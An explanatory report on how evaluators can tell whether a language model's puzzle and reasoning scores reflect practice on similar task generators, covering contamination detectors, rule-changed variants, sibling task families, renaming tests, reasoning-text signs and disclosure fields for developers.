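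Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried published screening methods on programming problems that matched test problems in substance but not in wording. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. They also gave a model supervised training on half of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other half. A model's score could therefore rise from practice on similar puzzles even if the developer deleted every test puzzle from the training data.

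Other detectors need no training data. They check whether a model assigns a text unusually high probability, which suggests that it learned that text. Reinforcement learning weakens this signal because it rewards correct results instead of teaching the model to reproduce fixed answers. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing on models trained this way.

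Their own detector, Self-Critique, prompts a model to solve a problem and then to solve it differently. It records the model's uncertainty at each token and flags the problem if the two patterns are very similar. This worked better, but it only detects training on particular problems. In the tests on knights-and-knaves and satisfiability puzzles, the "clean" examples were new puzzles of the kinds the model had practised. Even a perfect detector of this type would therefore classify a new puzzle from a practised generator as clean.

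Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for contamination in a model's internal layers, which outsiders cannot examine in a closed model.

### Rule-changed variants

A rule-changed variant alters one rule of a puzzle but keeps its format and, as far as possible, its difficulty. For example, a prompt could ask for numbers sorted by last digit instead of size. For 41, 7, 93, 18, 60, 2, 75 and 36, the correct answer is 60 41 2 93 75 36 7 18. A model that answers 2 7 18 36 41 60 75 93 has followed the old rule.

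The sign of practice is that, after a puzzle's rule changes, a model gives the answer that was correct under the old rule more often than comparable models that have not practised. If the puzzle is to order eight different numbers, random mistakes would almost never produce that answer, because there are 40,320 possible orders. A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the new rule may be harder.

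*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often models still use the ordinary ones. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) gives models new instructions but scores their answers by the rules used in training, so a high score means that the model ignored the new instructions.

An earlier study, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used knights-and-knaves puzzles. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini supervised training on sets of up to 1,000 puzzles, then altered the puzzles in six ways. Their memorization score is

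LiMem = share solved × (1 − share of those still solved after the change).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after a change, its score is 0.5, because it no longer solves 50 of the 100. The trained models scored about 0.5 on the training puzzles with eight people. When the prompt made knights the liars, the models solved almost none of the puzzles.

However, training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved the models' scores on puzzles with other numbers, so they had not merely memorized answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition of knights because they associate knights with honesty, an association that could also mislead a model with no practice.

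A model that has practised extensively on a generator through reinforcement learning may still pass such tests. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised accuracy on new puzzles with little or no rise in LiMem. The test altered puzzles by replacing or reordering the characters' statements, which only creates more puzzles from the same family.

Even a test that really changes the rules can fail to detect that a model has practised on the generator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a card game in which jacks, queens and kings each counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved scores under the new values, while supervised training lowered them. Doing well under changed rules is therefore some evidence of flexibility, but it does not rule out practice.

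Several studies have found that reasoning models fall back on familiar solutions. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered competition problems and measured accuracy only on attempts where the model had noticed the new condition. On altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49%, against 59% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that the reasoning model showed no advantage.

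Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, report that leading models solved 25 classic puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on 149 altered versions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that resemble famous riddles but have plain, literal answers. All nine were less accurate on these questions than on the real riddles. In about half of their attempts at these questions, the models looked for a trick that was not there.

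The models may have learned famous puzzles from the web, so these results do not show that any of them practised on a generator. General knowledge can have a similar effect. In *SciGame* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to discover altered scientific laws. On one set of laws, it succeeded in 9.7% of episodes with preset observations and 16.7% when it could choose what to observe.

Unequal difficulty can also cause false alarms. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports average accuracy of 96% on standard probability problems and 59% on counterintuitive ones, but notes that the counterintuitive problems were also more complex.

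*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) alters well-known puzzles to make them trivial, then sets the same trivial problems in a different context. Every model did better in the new context, so similarity to the well-known puzzles accounted for at least some of the failures. An evaluator who changes a sorting rule could use the same control by presenting the new rule in a story that does not resemble the usual prompt.

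### Sibling families

A sibling family is a newly written task family that resembles a public one and is about equally hard for models that have practised on neither. The evaluator tests the suspect model and a reference model on both families. The scores here are invented:

| Model | Public puzzle | New sibling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Reference, with no practice on either | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

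The reference model's gap of 4 points estimates how much harder the sibling is. The suspect's gap is 35 points, which leaves an excess of 31 points, and this excess is the sign of practice. With 200 puzzles in each of the four tests, the standard error of the excess is about six points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A single reference model is still weak evidence that two families are equally hard, because families that are equally hard for a model scoring about 70% may not be for a much stronger model. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) addresses this by testing many reference models and fitting a curve that predicts a model's score on one test from its score on the other. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, and the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model scores 72% on the original, 35 points above the prediction.

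The method can use reworded questions, new questions from the same source, or a different benchmark for the same task as its comparison test. A model that has practised on a generator should do well on the first two, since it can solve new puzzles of that kind. Only the different benchmark, which corresponds to a sibling family, is likely to reveal the practice. Dekoninck and colleagues call a gap on a different benchmark "by far the least severe" kind of contamination and advise caution, because small differences between benchmarks can affect scores. However, this gap matters most for a claim about general reasoning.

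The sibling must be neither too similar nor too different. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K and on 1,205 new problems written to resemble it. The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while leading models scored about the same. The comparison could reveal whether a model had memorised GSM8K's questions, but not whether it had practised school arithmetic heavily, because that would have raised both scores. If the sibling is too different, a gap in scores may only mean that the model lacks some unrelated skill.

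The puzzles in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) could be used to vary this distance. They are Sudoku-like six-by-six grids that combine rules from a pool of 49, with a controlled number of blank cells. An evaluator could replace one familiar rule at a time and see when the suspected model's scores begin to fall faster than those of the reference models.

Suitable reference models are hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, no model had training data that ended before the benchmark's release. In a larger collection of 69 models, the few that qualified were too old and weak for a useful comparison. Evaluators may therefore have to train their own reference model from an open model, leaving both families out of the training data. Dekoninck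 and colleagues note that some contamination in the reference models makes their test more conservative, so such contamination is more likely to hide a problem than to create a false alarm.

A suspect model may also be more familiar with the public puzzle than with the sibling because it learned the public one from strategy guides and worked examples, without any reinforcement learning on it. Conversely, practice on the public family can also improve performance on the sibling, which shrinks the gap and makes the practice harder to detect.

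### Surface changes

A surface change alters a puzzle's names, symbols or wording without changing its rules or solution. In Sudoku, for example, an evaluator can replace the digits with nine letters, because the puzzle doesn't use their numerical values. If a model's score drops sharply after such a change, the model may depend on symbols or a template from its training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* proposes that supervised training on one fixed template ties a model's actions to particular words.

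Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a large test of this kind. They generated 360 new planning tasks from eight families, including Blocks World and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They then replaced every meaningful name with a random string:

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
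|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |

The drops show that the models used the names, but not that they had practised on these tasks, because ordinary words also help a newcomer understand a puzzle. A small drop does not rule out practice either, because a model may still recognize the puzzle from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did so in its reasoning, for instance recognizing Sokoban as a game of pushing things around a grid. It consistently recognized four of the eight families. It still solved 134 tasks in the four it never recognized, compared with 141 under the ordinary names, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

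Renaming can also confuse a model that is able to solve the puzzle. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), o4-mini solved 60% of a set of disguised planning tasks, and 98% after the researchers asked it to translate the names back into meaningful ones. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B had more trouble with misleading English words as names than with gibberish, and that the misleading words made its reasoning longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Evaluators should therefore use neutral names and allow plenty of tokens.

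Evaluators can also count broken rules separately from poor choices. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) points out that people may also choose weaker chess moves in unfamiliar positions. But the rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them may slow down but should not start making illegal moves.

*Absurd World* (2026) varies symbols, actions and rules independently to find out which change caused a failure. A puzzle with both new names and a new rule could be hard because of either change.

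### Signs in the reasoning text

Unusually short solutions can be a sign of practice. Suppose a model uses 400 tokens on a typical public puzzle and 2,400 on a sibling, while a reference model uses 2,000 and 2,300. The first model may have learned a routine for the public puzzle through practice. But its developer may instead have rewarded brief answers, or the model may have found an efficient method without practising. For some closed models, evaluators see only a summary of the reasoning, so they can't easily measure its length.

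A model may also use a convention that the prompt never stated, as Gemini 3 Deep Think did with ARC's colour names. This is stronger evidence when the convention is rare. Recognizing Sokoban is weak evidence because many people know the game. But if a prompt omits the key to a grid's symbols and the model interprets them by a key found in only one puzzle library, the model has almost certainly seen that library's material. It could still have read the public code without training on the puzzles.

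In other cases, a model's reasoning replaces what the prompt says with something more familiar. Jang and colleagues altered a classic problem about breeding rabbits by making the first pair "permanently infertile". A reasoning model treated the pair as only temporarily infertile and gave the usual answer, the Fibonacci sequence. In another case, a model dismissed the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

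Jang and colleagues measure this tendency by comparing each paragraph of the reasoning with worked solutions to the original and altered problems. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one. Accuracy was largely unaffected until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. The reasoning can therefore show that a model is drifting towards a familiar solution even when its final answer is correct.

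This measure can give false alarms if the two solutions share many steps or phrases, so the evaluator also needs the ratio for a reference model. Automated reviews of reasoning are also imprecise. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' system for classifying reasoning errors agreed with human reviewers 71% of the time.

### What developers should disclose

A developer could remove much of this guesswork by publishing what the model practised on. To make a puzzle score interpretable, the statement would need at least these fields:

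| Field | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Every task family used, with a short summary of its rules and the version of the code | Shows whether the test family is new |
| Difficulty | The lowest and highest levels used in each family, including any that adaptive training reached | Shows whether the test sizes are new |
| Combinations | Which skills appeared together in one problem, and how many at a time | Shows whether the test combination is new |
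| Amount | The number of puzzles and attempts per family | Lets evaluators give a reference model similar practice |
| Earlier stages | The same details for the starting model and for any model whose answers it learned from | Reveals practice from before the latest training run |
| Test conditions | Puzzle settings, seeds, prompt, attempts, token limit and any tools | Lets others repeat the test |

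Some research papers already supply several of these details. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains on Zebra puzzles from *Reasoning Gym* with either six people and five characteristics or seven people and six characteristics. Its harder test has seven of each, and the paper gives the seed. Readers can therefore tell that the test uses a familiar task family at a size this training did not include. The extra characteristic multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 7!, or 5,040.

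A similar existing proposal would not cover practice on a generator. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who report results on public tests should also publish their training data or statistics on how much of the test it contains. Only nine of the 30 models they examined met this standard. But they define overlap as training on "the very data" used in the test, so a developer whose model had practised on a million other Sudoku grids could truthfully report zero overlap.

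Developers who object that a list of environments would reveal commercial secrets could publish the environments' names and difficulty ranges without the code, or give the full list to an independent auditor.

A developer's statement about its training data can also be wrong by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3, an open model, even though its developers had screened their data for test questions. Outsiders could find the mistake because the data was public, and the developers have since corrected it. For a closed model, an evaluator could run a sibling comparison on some families the developer says it never used. A large excess gap would be a reason to ask for the training records.
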